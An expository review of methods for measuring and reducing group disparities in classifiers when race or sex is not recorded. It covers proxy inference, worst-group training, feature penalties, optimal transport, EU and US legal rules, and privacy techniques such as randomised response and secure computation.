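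Equalising rates between guessed groups minimises the largest possible true gap only when the attribute predictor makes both kinds of error equally often. The same holds for parity. Suppose guessed group 1 contains 80 members of a and 20 of b, guessed group 2 contains 100 members of b, and the lender accepts 30 people from each. The true gap could be anywhere from 29 points in favour of b to 13 in favour of a. If the lender accepts about 37 people from guessed group 1, the guessed groups' acceptance rates differ, but the true gap is at most about 21 points in either direction.

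Bharti and colleagues choose the decision rule by solving a linear program that minimises prediction loss while keeping the worst-case gap between groups as small as possible. They applied it to a classifier that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays, with sex as the attribute. The sex predictor was wrong for only 2.3% of images, but it made one kind of error about twice as often as the other. The correction reduced the worst-case gap in true positive rates from about 10 points to 6, with a small increase in prediction loss. In a simulation where the attribute predictor had a 4% error rate and all its errors were of one kind, equalising rates across the predicted groups made the worst-case gap in false positive rates larger than it was for the uncorrected classifier.

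On the X-rays, the simpler correction produced smaller true gaps. Bharti and colleagues reply that nobody could know this in practice. That is a good reason to prefer their method when a guarantee matters, as in medicine, but a developer who wants the smallest likely gap may do better with the simpler correction.

### The argument for weaker proxies

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should prefer inaccurate proxies because they reveal less about each person. Their method estimates the proxies' error rates from how often several proxies agree, then uses these rates to correct the measured gap. Suppose two proxies are equally accurate, their errors are independent and the groups are the same size. If they agree on 58% of people, each must be right 70% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. When the group sizes and both kinds of error are unknown, the method needs at least three proxies,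 and three are enough.

On COMPAS, three programs that guess race from names were right for 69% of defendants on average. The true parity gap was about 20 percentage points. Depending on the classifier, estimates from uncorrected guesses were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap, and estimates weighted by probability were off by 58% to 67%. The correction reduced the error to between 11% and 31%.

That best result came from a version that assumes the proxies have the same error rates for accepted and refused people within each true group. Zhu and colleagues introduced their method to avoid this assumption, but the version that does so, by estimating separate error rates, had errors of 15% to 45%. Three programs that use the same names also tend to make the same mistakes. Because the correction treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, it would then overestimate the proxies' accuracy and leave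 the estimated gap too small.

The correction works better when the errors are independent. On celebrity photographs, Zhu and colleagues flipped 40% of a sex predictor's guesses at random, which left it right 58% of the time. The uncorrected estimate of the gap was off by 78%, and the two corrected estimates by 9% and 20%. They also trained classifiers to detect smiles while trying to close the gap between the sexes. Training with uncorrected guesses left a gap of 5.8 points at 84.2% accuracy. Training with corrected guesses left between 1.5 and 4.5 points at 84.7% to 86.0%, and training with the true attribute left 2.1 points at 86.5%.

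Flipping 40% of guesses gives a form of privacy, because someone who sees the noisy guess can revise their estimate of the odds that a person belongs to a group by a factor of at most 1.5. But a company that holds the photograph and the original predictor can make the accurate guess again. Low average accuracy also does not protect everyone, because a proxy that is right for 69% of people may be right almost every time for those with distinctive names.

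Weak proxies also require more data. At 58% accuracy, with equal groups and symmetrical errors, the gap measured with the proxy is about 0.17 times the true gap. Dividing the measured gap by 0.17 to estimate the true one multiplies the sampling error by about six, so the developer needs roughly 35 times as many people as with the true attribute. Weak proxies may be enough for a very large company, but they aren't a better choice for anyone who mainly needs a reliable estimate.

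### Unequal errors and stereotyping by name

Newer proxies still produce inaccurate guesses. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 pandemic loans to American small businesses whose owners had reported their race. Every method counted too many white owners and too few Black ones. Some overstated the racial gaps in borrowing from online lenders, others understated them, and some reversed their direction.

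No method was best on every measure, and guessing individuals' race more accurately didn't guarantee better estimates of the gaps between races. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* introduces BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race. Its estimates were close to the actual gaps between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers, which Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez attribute to differences between countries of origin. NamePrism, a machine-learning method that more than 170 papers have cited, performed worst on about half of the measures. The data gave the ZIP codes of businesses rather than homes, which may have made the methods that use location less accurate.

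American lenders made similar complaints about the CFPB. Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau's Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* reports that a study commissioned by a lenders' trade association found significant bias and high error rates in BISG. The association stood to gain from that result. But part of the study tested an 80% cut-off for assigning people to a group, and Dong and colleagues' figures confirm that such a cut-off is a bad way to use the probabilities.

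Even an accurate proxy raises ethical problems. Inferring race from a name and address means assigning people a race without their consent. A woman's predicted race may change when she takes her husband's surname. The inferred race can also be sensitive whether it is right or wrong, and people who don't know about it can't correct it.

A lender can limit the harm by using the probabilities only during training, keeping them from the staff who make decisions, and deleting them afterwards. If nobody measures the gap, the classifier may still infer race indirectly, so a temporary, restricted guess seems better than none when the gap is likely to be large. This argument is much weaker if the lender never checks the guesses against the race people report for themselves, because the lender is then intruding on their privacy without knowing whether the true gap has shrunk.

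## Training without individual attribute data

Some training methods work without recording or guessing any individual's group. They avoid assigning people a race or sex without their consent, and they create no file of guesses that could be leaked or misused. They may also protect groups that nobody thought to list. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of speech recognisers, which make more mistakes with minority accents. A company could hardly list every accent in advance, let alone ask each user for theirs. BISG covers only six racial and ethnic categories, but a method that finds the people a model serves badly could also help those who share a dialect, a disability or a combination of traits.

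### Distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result. The problem can get worse over time if users who get poor results leave, because the next version of the model then has even less data about people like them.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off part of the data. In Hashimoto and colleagues' version, the developer supplies one number, α, the smallest share of the population that a protected group might have. The method then considers every population Q that reweighting the people in the data P could produce, within the limit

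E_P[ (Q/P − 1)² ] ≤ (1/α − 1)².

If the worst-off group's share is at least α, one of these reweightings matches that group. The highest loss over all the reweightings is then at least as high as the group's loss, so reducing this maximum limits the group's loss even though nobody knows who belongs to the group. The limit on the reweightings is wider than necessary. For α = 10% it is 81, but 1/α − 1 = 9 would already include every group of that size.

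In practice, the developer chooses a cut-off η and uses gradient descent to minimise

E[ max(0, ℓ − η)² ],

where ℓ is a person's loss. With η = 0.5, someone with a loss of 0.4 has no influence, a loss of 1 adds 0.25 and a loss of 2 adds 2.25. The developer repeats this for different values of η and keeps the one that gives the lowest bound.

The bound is tight when members of the same group have similar losses, and very loose when errors are spread across groups. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of every group, and α = 10%. One permitted reweighting puts all the weight on the misclassified people, so the bound on the worst group's error rate is 100%.

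Hashimoto and colleagues first simulated two groups whose members left in proportion to the classifier's errors. With ordinary training, accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while DRO kept it at about 80%. They then trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers who used the systems to retype tweets. In simulations based on this feedback, DRO raised median satisfaction with African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with Standard American English fell slightly. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they retyped, so the test is only a rough guide to how speakers of that dialect would react.

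Hashimoto and colleagues warned that their method is unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the worst-off part of the data may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to find groups more selectively. They assume that a disadvantaged group's members tend to have similar features and labels, while errors scattered at random are more likely to be noise. Their method, ARL, alternates between two models:

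1. A classifier trains on everyone's data, with some people's losses counting more than others'.
2. A second model, the adversary, receives each person's features and label and gives them a number f between 0 and 1. It trains to make the classifier's weighted loss as large as possible.
3. Each person's new weight is 1 + n f / (sum of everyone's f), where n is the number of people, so nobody's weight falls below 1.
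4. The classifier trains again with the new weights.

The adversary has to be simple, because a very flexible one could pick out individual outliers. On the small datasets in the paper, a linear adversary worked best.

Lahoti and colleagues withheld race and sex during training and tuning, then used them to find the group with the lowest AUROC. The table gives that group's AUROC. They tuned DRO in two ways, and the table shows the better result.

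| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL brought small gains on two datasets and a small loss on COMPAS. The gain was larger for the smallest group in Adult, whose AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that COMPAS was harder partly because its features and labels are less predictive of race. A linear model using them predicted race correctly for 61% of people in COMPAS, compared with 90% in Adult and 94% in the law school data. If this explanation is right, ARL works best where a proxy would also work well.

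### Equal errors and unequal acceptance

Both methods are designed to reduce errors, whereas parity concerns acceptance rates. The table shows a lender's decisions about 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Would repay | Accepted, would repay | Accepted, would not repay | Errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 55 | 5 | 10 | 60% |
| Group B | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 20% |

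The lender's error rate is 10% in both groups, but the parity gap is 40 percentage points and the mutual information between decision and group is 0.12 bits.

Methods that minimise the worst group's error rate would even work against parity here. To accept 40 people from each group, a lender with perfect foresight would still have to refuse 20 people in A who would repay and accept 20 in B who would not. That doubles the error rate to 20% in both groups, and any other common acceptance rate raises it further in one group.

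Tests on real data found the same conflict. *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compared ARL with ordinary training and measured the gap between the groups' average scores. ARL widened the gap from 8.9 to 14.1 points on Adult, from 17.1 to 28.6 on COMPAS and from 1.6 to 2.2 on law school data. Among people with the favourable label, ARL narrowed the gap on all three datasets.

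ARL's weights probably explain much of the increase on Adult. Lahoti and colleagues found that the weights clustered near 1 and 4, and that high earners got high weights even when the classifier already classified them correctly. A model that predicted high income from sex alone would give men a score of 30% and women 11%, their rates of high income in one version of the data. Counting every high earner four times would raise these scores to 63% and 33% and widen the gap from 19 points to 30.

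Lahoti and colleagues don't claim to achieve parity, and they say that their goal permits inequalities between groups. They also show that narrowing a gap can leave the worst-off group with less accurate predictions. On the Adult dataset, a method that reduced differences in false positive rates had a lowest group AUROC of 0.835, which was worse than the result from ordinary training.

### Noisy labels and the case for worst-group accuracy

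The people with the highest losses may have wrong labels. In their survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) object that the "least advantaged group" may consist mainly of misclassified cases. Improving predictions for these cases may not help disadvantaged communities, and it makes the model sensitive to outliers.

Lahoti and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random in the Adult data and setting DRO's minimum group share at 20%. DRO and ARL did about equally well for women until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, when DRO got sharply worse. ARL also got worse as the noise increased.

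ARL handles random label errors more easily because its adversary can't find a pattern in them. But if past managers underrated good employees from one group, the errors form a pattern. A classifier that rated these employees fairly would have a high loss on them, so ARL would increase their weights until the classifier reproduced the managers' ratings. A parity penalty would push the classifier away from those ratings. Worst-case methods therefore depend even more than ordinary training on accurate labels.

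One reply is that accuracy for the worst-off group is worth having for its own sake, whatever the effect on acceptance rates. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, defend this aim for cases where the developer knows the groups. They point out that equalising error rates may make predictions worse for one group without improving them for another. A minimax model avoids this by minimising the highest group error rate. If the best model with equal error rates has a 15% error rate in every group, the minimax model has an error rate of at most 15% in any group. One of their examples is predicting which children are at risk of harm, where most of the people concerned are disadvantaged and nobody gains from extra errors.

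The reply is convincing for medical diagnosis and speech recognition, where people want a correct result. It is weaker for job interviews, where an applicant who is accurately refused still loses the opportunity.

Recent experiments show how much worst-group accuracy depends on knowing the groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an income prediction task in which the worst group's accuracy was 8% with ordinary training and 3% with standard DRO. Group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among known groups, raised it to 56%, and the paper's own method reached 61%.

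Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and *ProME* (2026) is one of several attempts to construct useful groups from the data instead. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) adapts models already trained on many tables of data. Across five datasets, its method averaged 72.6% worst-group accuracy with estimated groups and 73.7% with the true ones, a difference of about one percentage point. Group DRO with the true groups averaged 71.8%. As the lending example shows, we can't infer from these accuracy figures how much missing labels would affect parity.

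### Penalising related features

FairRF, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, does aim at parity. The developer names some features that should be related to S, and the method treats them as stand-ins for it. The classifier still uses these features, but a penalty discourages its scores from varying with them:

prediction loss + η Σ λ_j |Cov(x_j, R)| + β Σ λ_j².

Here x_j is a named feature and λ_j is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the last term stops one feature from getting all the weight. Training alternates between improving the classifier and recalculating the weights.

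Zhao and colleagues justify this with a theorem. If the score is uncorrelated with a feature, and the feature's correlation with S is ρ, then the correlation between the score and S is at most √(1 − ρ²) in size. This is a weak guarantee unless the feature almost determines S. For ρ = 0.9 the limit is 0.44, which would allow the average scores of two equal-sized groups to differ by up to 0.26 if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. For ρ = 0.5 the limit is 0.87, which rules out very little. Even a correlation of zero would only equalise the groups' average scores, not necessarily the rest of their score distributions.

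Because the method sets the weights to make the penalty small, the features most strongly related to the score get the least weight. For example, if two features have covariances of 0.1 and 0.3 with the score and β = 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. This weighting preserves accuracy, but it weakens the penalty where dependence is greatest.

The table gives accuracy, then the gap in average scores in percentage points. S is sex in Adult and the law school data, and race in COMPAS.

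| Training | Adult | COMPAS | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.6%, 8.9 | 68.1%, 17.1 | 80.5%, 1.6 |
| Penalty with the true S | 84.5%, 5.8 | 67.4%, 12.2 | 80.1%, 0.4 |
| Related features deleted | 80.1%, 7.1 | 59.5%, 18.5 | 76.3%, 1.5 |
| FairRF | 83.2%, 6.6 | 66.1%, 14.3 | 79.6%, 0.7 |

FairRF narrowed the gap on every dataset and did better than deleting the features, but it's unclear how much the choice of features helped. On Adult, Zhao and colleagues used age, relationship and marital status. Randomly chosen features left a smaller gap of 5.7 points, with almost the same accuracy. The penalty may have worked there partly by pulling everyone's scores together. On COMPAS, the random features did worse, with a gap of 16.1 points and 63.7% accuracy. FairWS, which infers a hidden attribute from the same three Adult features, left a gap two points smaller than FairRF's at about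 the same accuracy.

Choosing the features also requires information about S. To know that marital status is related to sex, or how strongly, someone needs data or experience linking the two. In two of the three tests, the related features included another sensitive attribute (sex in COMPAS and race in the law school data). A bank that isn't allowed to ask about sex or race couldn't repeat those tests.

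Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, fit a model of hidden groups to each candidate feature, or to small sets of them, and select one of the resulting groupings. They then subtract the part of every feature that this grouping predicts, and penalise any remaining dependence of the predicted probabilities on the grouping. They report large reductions in disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

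The selection step is the weak point. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lin and Booth choose the grouping by how similar outcomes are across the inferred groups, sometimes balanced against accuracy. This criterion could favour a grouping that misses the real disparity or, as with FairWS, represents the wrong attribute.

### Group-blind optimal transport

*Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (Zhou and Mareček, 2023) replaces individual records of S with statistics about each group. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while changing the values as little as possible overall. In the paper's example, a school changes its entrance exam, and applicants from a disadvantaged group, who have fewer resources to adapt, score lower than before. The school wants to convert the new marks with one rule for all applicants, so that both groups have the same distribution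 of marks.

The method requires:

- the distribution, within each group, of the features that it will adjust, for example from a census
- applicants who are an unbiased sample of the population that those distributions describe
- a sensitive attribute with only two groups
- features with a limited number of possible values, each of which occurs in the data.

It doesn't require any applicant's group, either to calculate the conversion rule or to apply it, and it doesn't need the labels Y.

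For each mark i, the school calculates

V_i = [ P(i | group 0) − P(i | group 1) ] / P(i).

Let γ_ij be the share of all applicants whose mark changes from i to j. The two groups end up with the same distribution if, for every new mark j,

Σ_i γ_ij V_i = 0.

The method searches the conversion rules that meet this condition and give the chosen overall distribution of marks. It selects the rule that minimizes the sum of the cost and a term that spreads the changes out. The developer can also relax the condition to allow small departures from zero.

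By Bayes' rule, V equals D(x) in the best group-blind decision rule, up to sign. The population statistics therefore contain the same information as an attribute predictor for those features. The school never attaches a guess to a named applicant, which improves privacy, but its decisions still depend on what an applicant's marks suggest about their group.

In the earlier example, the four equally common types of applicant had D values of 1.2, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.8. The condition allows a rule to give types 1 and 3 one new mark and types 2 and 4 another, because the values cancel within each pair. A bank that accepts the first pair makes the same decisions as the best group-blind rule. With fewer possible marks, the condition can remove much more useful information. If an exam has only two marks and the groups differ at all, the new mark must be unrelated to the old one, which makes the exam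 useless.

Zhou and Mareček tested their method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, allowing small departures from the condition. Their method brought the ratio of acceptance rates closer to 1 about as well as an older method that trains on each person's S. Its results varied less between runs than those of the older one, and the loss of accuracy was fairly small.

These results don't guarantee parity, partly because the method equalises only the features it adjusts. For sex in the Adult data, Zhou and Mareček adjusted age and working hours but not education, on which the classifier relied heavily, and the ratio improved less than it did for race. The final decision can also reintroduce dependence. The method splits each person into several weighted copies with different feature values, and the experiments accepted a person if the weighted average of the copies' predictions was at least 0.05.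 The condition makes the adjusted features of a randomly drawn copy independent of group, but it doesn't ensure that decisions made by thresholding the average are independent of group.

The experiments also calculated V from the recorded race or sex of the people in the data, because no separate population statistics were available. They therefore don't show what happens when applicants differ from the population, for example because members of one group with low marks are less likely to apply. In some places, a developer couldn't use the method for race. Zhou and Mareček note that France, for example, doesn't record race or ethnicity even in its census.

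## Recording the attribute under legal and privacy safeguards

A lender can ask applicants for S directly instead of relying on proxies and population statistics. If a random sample of applicants state their group, the lender can estimate the missing joint distribution of decisions and groups. In the earlier worked example, the gap could be anything from 0 to 40 points. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants all answered truthfully, the lender could measure the gap with a standard error of about 3 points. It would need no assumptions about surnames or neighbourhoods, and would hold sensitive data on 1,000 people instead of guesses about everyone.

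Few institutions record the sensitive attribute under legal and privacy safeguards. Sometimes the law forbids recording it. Applicants may fear that their answer will count against them, and some decline to give one. A lender may fear that its records will become evidence in a lawsuit. Sensitive data require extra security and paperwork, and a lender that never measures a gap between groups avoids the cost of correcting it.

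### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't special categories, so a European bank can record them under the GDPR's ordinary rules. One exception to this ban, Article 9(2)(g), covers processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. The EU's AI Act of 2024 relied on it to let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias.

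The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that permission with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use a system without having developed it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring model. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
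- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

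The GDPR still applies alongside these conditions. According to the National Law Review, EU data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for a strict necessity test, a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

A bank that wants to measure a parity gap can make a good case that it meets the first and last conditions, because the gap is usually unidentified without S. The deletion rule is harder to work with, because a gap can return when the mix of applicants changes, and the bank would then have to collect the data again. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent the bank from giving the raw answers to an independent auditor, which would otherwise be an obvious safeguard.

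Article 4a permits organisations to look for bias but doesn't require them to. The AI Act will separately require providers to check high-risk systems for bias, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### American law

In the United States, lenders must record race and sex for mortgages, but Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars them from asking about either for most other consumer credit. A lender may still ask as part of a self-test to check its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer. For small-business loans, a 2010 law requires lenders to collect data including the owners' race, sex and ethnicity. The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) revised the detailed rules,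 effective 30 June 2026, but lenders don't have to comply until 1 January 2028.

Another change in 2026 gave lenders less reason to measure gaps. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule in force since 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact, from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well.

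In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center opposes the change but points out that disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages, under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. The rules on what lenders may ask have not changed. A coalition led by the National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026 to overturn the new rule. It didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

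The amended regulation still prohibits neutral-looking criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, if they are designed or applied to intentionally advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A court might apply this prohibition to the best group-blind rule, which deliberately favours applicants whose features are typical of one group. An American car lender may therefore have little federal incentive to enforce parity and some legal risk if it does.

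### Randomised response

A lender can estimate each group's acceptance rate without knowing anyone's group for certain. In randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, people add noise to their own answers before sending them. With two groups, each person (or an app on their phone) reports the true group with probability

π = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the other group. This satisfies local differential privacy, which means that any given answer is at most e^ε times as likely to come from a member of one group as from a member of the other. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, people tell the truth 75% of the time.

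Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. Group a has 4,000 members, of whom the lender accepts 1,200 (30%), and group b has 6,000, of whom it accepts 3,000 (50%). The lender knows only that it accepted 4,200 people in total. With π = 75%, about 3,000 + 1,500 = 4,500 applicants report group a, and the lender has accepted 900 + 750 = 1,650 of them. The acceptance rate in reported group a is therefore 36.7%, and in reported group b it is 46.4%. To recover the true rates, let n be the number of applicants in group a and x the number of those whom the lender accepted:

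0.75n + 0.25(10,000 − n) = 4,500, so n = 4,000

0.75x + 0.25(4,200 − x) = 1,650, so x = 1,200.

Group a's acceptance rate is 1,200/4,000 = 30%. Subtraction gives 3,000/6,000 = 50% for group b.

In practice the number of false answers varies by chance. Solving either equation requires dividing by 2π − 1, which is 0.5 here, so any random error in the reported counts is doubled. The table shows how the standard error of the recovered gap grows as privacy increases.

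| Chance of a true answer | ε | Gap between reported groups | Standard error of recovered gap | Applicants needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 20.0 points | 1.0 point | 1× |
| 88% | 2 | 15.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.8× |
| 75% | 1.1 | 9.7 points | 2.0 points | 4.4× |
| 62% | 0.5 | 4.7 points | 4.2 points | 19× |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 1.0 point | 21 points | 450× |

A bank with 10,000 applicants can use an ε of 1 or 2, but at 0.1 the answers are almost useless. More categories make the problem harder. With six racial groups and ε = ln 3, people would report their true group only 37.5% of the time.

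Noisy answers have a large advantage over proxies such as BISG, whose errors are often related to decisions. Errors in randomised response come from a random draw with known probabilities, so they are independent of income, address and everything else about the applicant. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove that a classifier that ignores the noisy answers satisfies exact parity between the reported groups if and only if it does so between the true groups. As with a proxy, a small gap between the reported groups still means a larger gap between the true ones.

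The result can fail if the classifier takes the noisy answers as input. Suppose each group has 100 members and π = 75%, so that reported group a contains 75 members of a and 25 of b, and reported group b contains 25 members of a and 75 of b. A bank accepts 50 members of a from reported group a, and 25 members of a and 25 of b from reported group b. It has accepted half of each reported group, but 75% of a and only 25% of b.

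### Trusted parties and secure computation

If applicants trust someone to hold their true answers, the holder can add noise to the published totals instead of to each answer. This method, called central differential privacy, is much more accurate. In the example above, the holder would add random noise to four counts, the numbers of accepted and refused applicants in each group, and publish the results. For ε = ln 3, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.6 people per count. It adds less than 0.1 points of error to the gap, negligible compared with the sampling error of 1 point.

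Mutual information is harder to publish this way, because one record can change it a lot when some combination of group and decision is rare. With 10,000 people, one record can change it by up to about 0.0015 bits, as much as a real gap of 4 or 5 percentage points between equal-sized groups would. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, therefore replace it with total variation distance. Here, that is half the sum of the absolute differences between P(ŷ,s) and P(ŷ)P(s). For two groups and two decisions, it equals 2p(1−p) times the size of the parity gap, where p is one group's share. They apply their measures to the labels in a dataset rather than to a classifier's decisions. On 10,000 Adult records with ε = 1, the measures ranked the dependence of income on education, sex and race in the same order as the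 parity gaps of two privately trained classifiers.

Secure computation removes the need for one trusted holder by splitting each answer between two organisations. Suppose membership of group a counts as 1 and membership of group b as 0. An applicant in group a picks a random number below a million, say 417,203, and sends it to the lender, then sends 582,798 to a second organisation. The two numbers add up to 1,000,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a million. Each number is random on its own, so neither organisation can learn the applicant's group from the number it receives. Each organisation adds up its numbers for the accepted applicants. They then add their totals together and divide by a million, and the remainder is the number of accepted applicants in group a.

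The count stays exact despite the privacy protection, but applicants must trust the two organisations not to pool their individual numbers. Exact totals can also reveal someone's group. If the organisations publish a count for 100 accepted applicants and then another after adding one more, the difference is the added applicant's answer. Mozannar and colleagues note that a classifier trained through secure computation can leak individual information in a similar way. The safest arrangement combines secure computation with added noise. It is unclear whether the EU's ban on transmitting sensitive data to other parties would apply to the applicants' random-looking numbers.

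### Training on private answers

Mozannar and colleagues also train classifiers on noisy answers, aiming for equalized odds. On half the data, they train a classifier that uses only the features and has similar error rates across the reported groups. On the other half, they estimate the true groups' error rates by reversing the noise, then adjust decisions using the classifier's output and each person's noisy answer. On 48,842 Adult records with sex as S, this second step reduced unfairness at every privacy level they tried, but it also lowered accuracy, especially when privacy was stronger. The method requires every applicant's noisy answer at decision time, so a lender that must be group-blind could not use it.

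A lender might instead have true answers from a few people and noisy ones from the rest. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, tested this with 20% true answers and 80% noisy ones. Their method, FairSP, learns to predict the true group from the features and both kinds of answer. It then trains a classifier against critic models trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's internal representation. The table gives accuracy, then the parity gap in percentage points, for ε = 0.5. S is sex in Adult and race in the other two datasets.

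| Training | Adult | COMPAS | Medical survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network that sees the attribute | 84.8%, 9.1 | 67.0%, 13.8 | 86.1%, 4.5 |
| Attribute removed | 84.9%, 8.4 | 67.3%, 13.0 | 86.1%, 4.7 |
| Critic with true answers only | 84.9%, 8.4 | 67.2%, 13.1 | 86.1%, 4.8 |
| Critics with true and noisy answers | 84.8%, 8.1 | 67.2%, 12.9 | 86.1%, 4.4 |
| FairSP | 84.7%, 7.8 | 67.0%, 12.7 | 86.0%, 4.1 |

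FairSP has the smallest gap on each dataset and loses almost no accuracy, but none of these classifiers is near parity. On Adult, removing the attribute alone achieved about half of the improvement. Training with 4,884 true answers did no better than removing the attribute, although thousands of answers are plenty for measuring a gap. The critics were probably too weak, so the experiment is poor evidence of how useful the answers could be. FairSP's results on Adult also stayed fairly stable when the share of true answers fell to 0.02%, or about five people. This may mean that the correction works with very little data, as Chen and colleagues believe, but it may equally mean that the true answers were contributing little.

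The correction also has a theoretical drawback. Errors in randomised answers are unrelated to the features, but FairSP replaces those answers with predictions made from the features, and the errors in these predictions may well be related to the features. The theorem behind FairSP assumes that, among people with the favourable label in each true group, the corrected attribute is independent of the network's representation. This assumption is doubtful when both are computed from the same features. The theorem also concerns acceptance rates among people with the favourable label, not parity.

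### People who decline to answer

Refusals to report the attribute can distort the measured gap, as in the earlier example of a bank whose rejected applicants withheld their race. According to Mozannar and colleagues, the parity gap is not distorted if, within each group, whether people answer is unrelated to the decision. For equalized odds, answering only has to be unrelated to the decision among people with the same group and label.

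Suppose that half of a group would repay a loan, and that the bank accepts 80% of those people and 20% of the rest, or 50% overall. If 90% of those who would repay state their group but only 30% of the others do, the acceptance rate among those who answer is 65%, which is 15 points too high. The acceptance rates calculated separately for people who would and would not repay are still 80% and 20%, provided that willingness to answer depends only on group and label.

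A bank can calculate how far nonresponse could distort the measured gap in acceptance rates, because it knows its decisions about the people who declined to state their group. Suppose it samples 1,000 applicants and 100 of them decline. The other 900 are split equally between groups a and b, and the bank accepted half of each group and half of the decliners. If all the accepted decliners belong to a and all the rejected ones to b, the true acceptance rates are 275/500 and 225/500, a gap of 10 points. The gap could also be 10 points the other way. If 30% decline, it could be as large as 30 points in either direction. Asking before the decision at least prevents applicants from withholding their answer because they were rejected. Adding noise to the answers might persuade more people to respond, but only if they understand and believe the privacy promise.

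### Leaks and distrust

Fairness training can expose people in the data. Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. A successful attack can harm the person, for example if everyone in the data has a criminal record. The attacker guesses that the record was included if the model's loss on it is low.

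They generated 2,500 artificial records and trained networks on half of them, with and without an equalized odds constraint. The smallest subgroup, members of the minority group with the unfavourable label, made up about 2% of the data, so each training set contained about 25 of them. Against this subgroup, the attack was right 61.8% of the time for ordinary networks and 69.2% for constrained ones, compared with 50% for guessing. For the other subgroups, the constraint changed the attack's accuracy by less than one percentage point. One person's risk of identification rose from 63% without the constraint to 93% with it.

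The cause seems to be memorisation. The constraint raised accuracy on the subgroup's training records from 50% to 79%. It cut the largest gap in error rates to 0.1 points on the training data, but the gap was still 27.5 points on new data. Parity may create less pressure to memorise, because a classifier can equalise acceptance rates without getting each person's label right. These attacks assume that the attacker can choose the best cut-off for each subgroup, so their results are close to the worst case. A lender avoids the problem if it uses recorded attributes only to measure the gap and adds noise to the published figure.

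Some communities have stronger reasons to refuse to disclose the attribute. In the occupied Netherlands, German authorities used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood figures that helped the army round up Japanese Americans. A trusted holder's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind a later government, so deleting the data promptly and adding noise at the source protect people better.

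Randomised response protects people only partly. In the loan example, an answer of a raises the probability that a person belongs to group a from 40% to 67%, and someone who also knows the person's features may guess more accurately. The calculation that estimates a group's acceptance rate can also estimate its share of each neighbourhood. The 1942 figures were of this kind, so disguising individual answers does little to protect a community that fears being located as a group.

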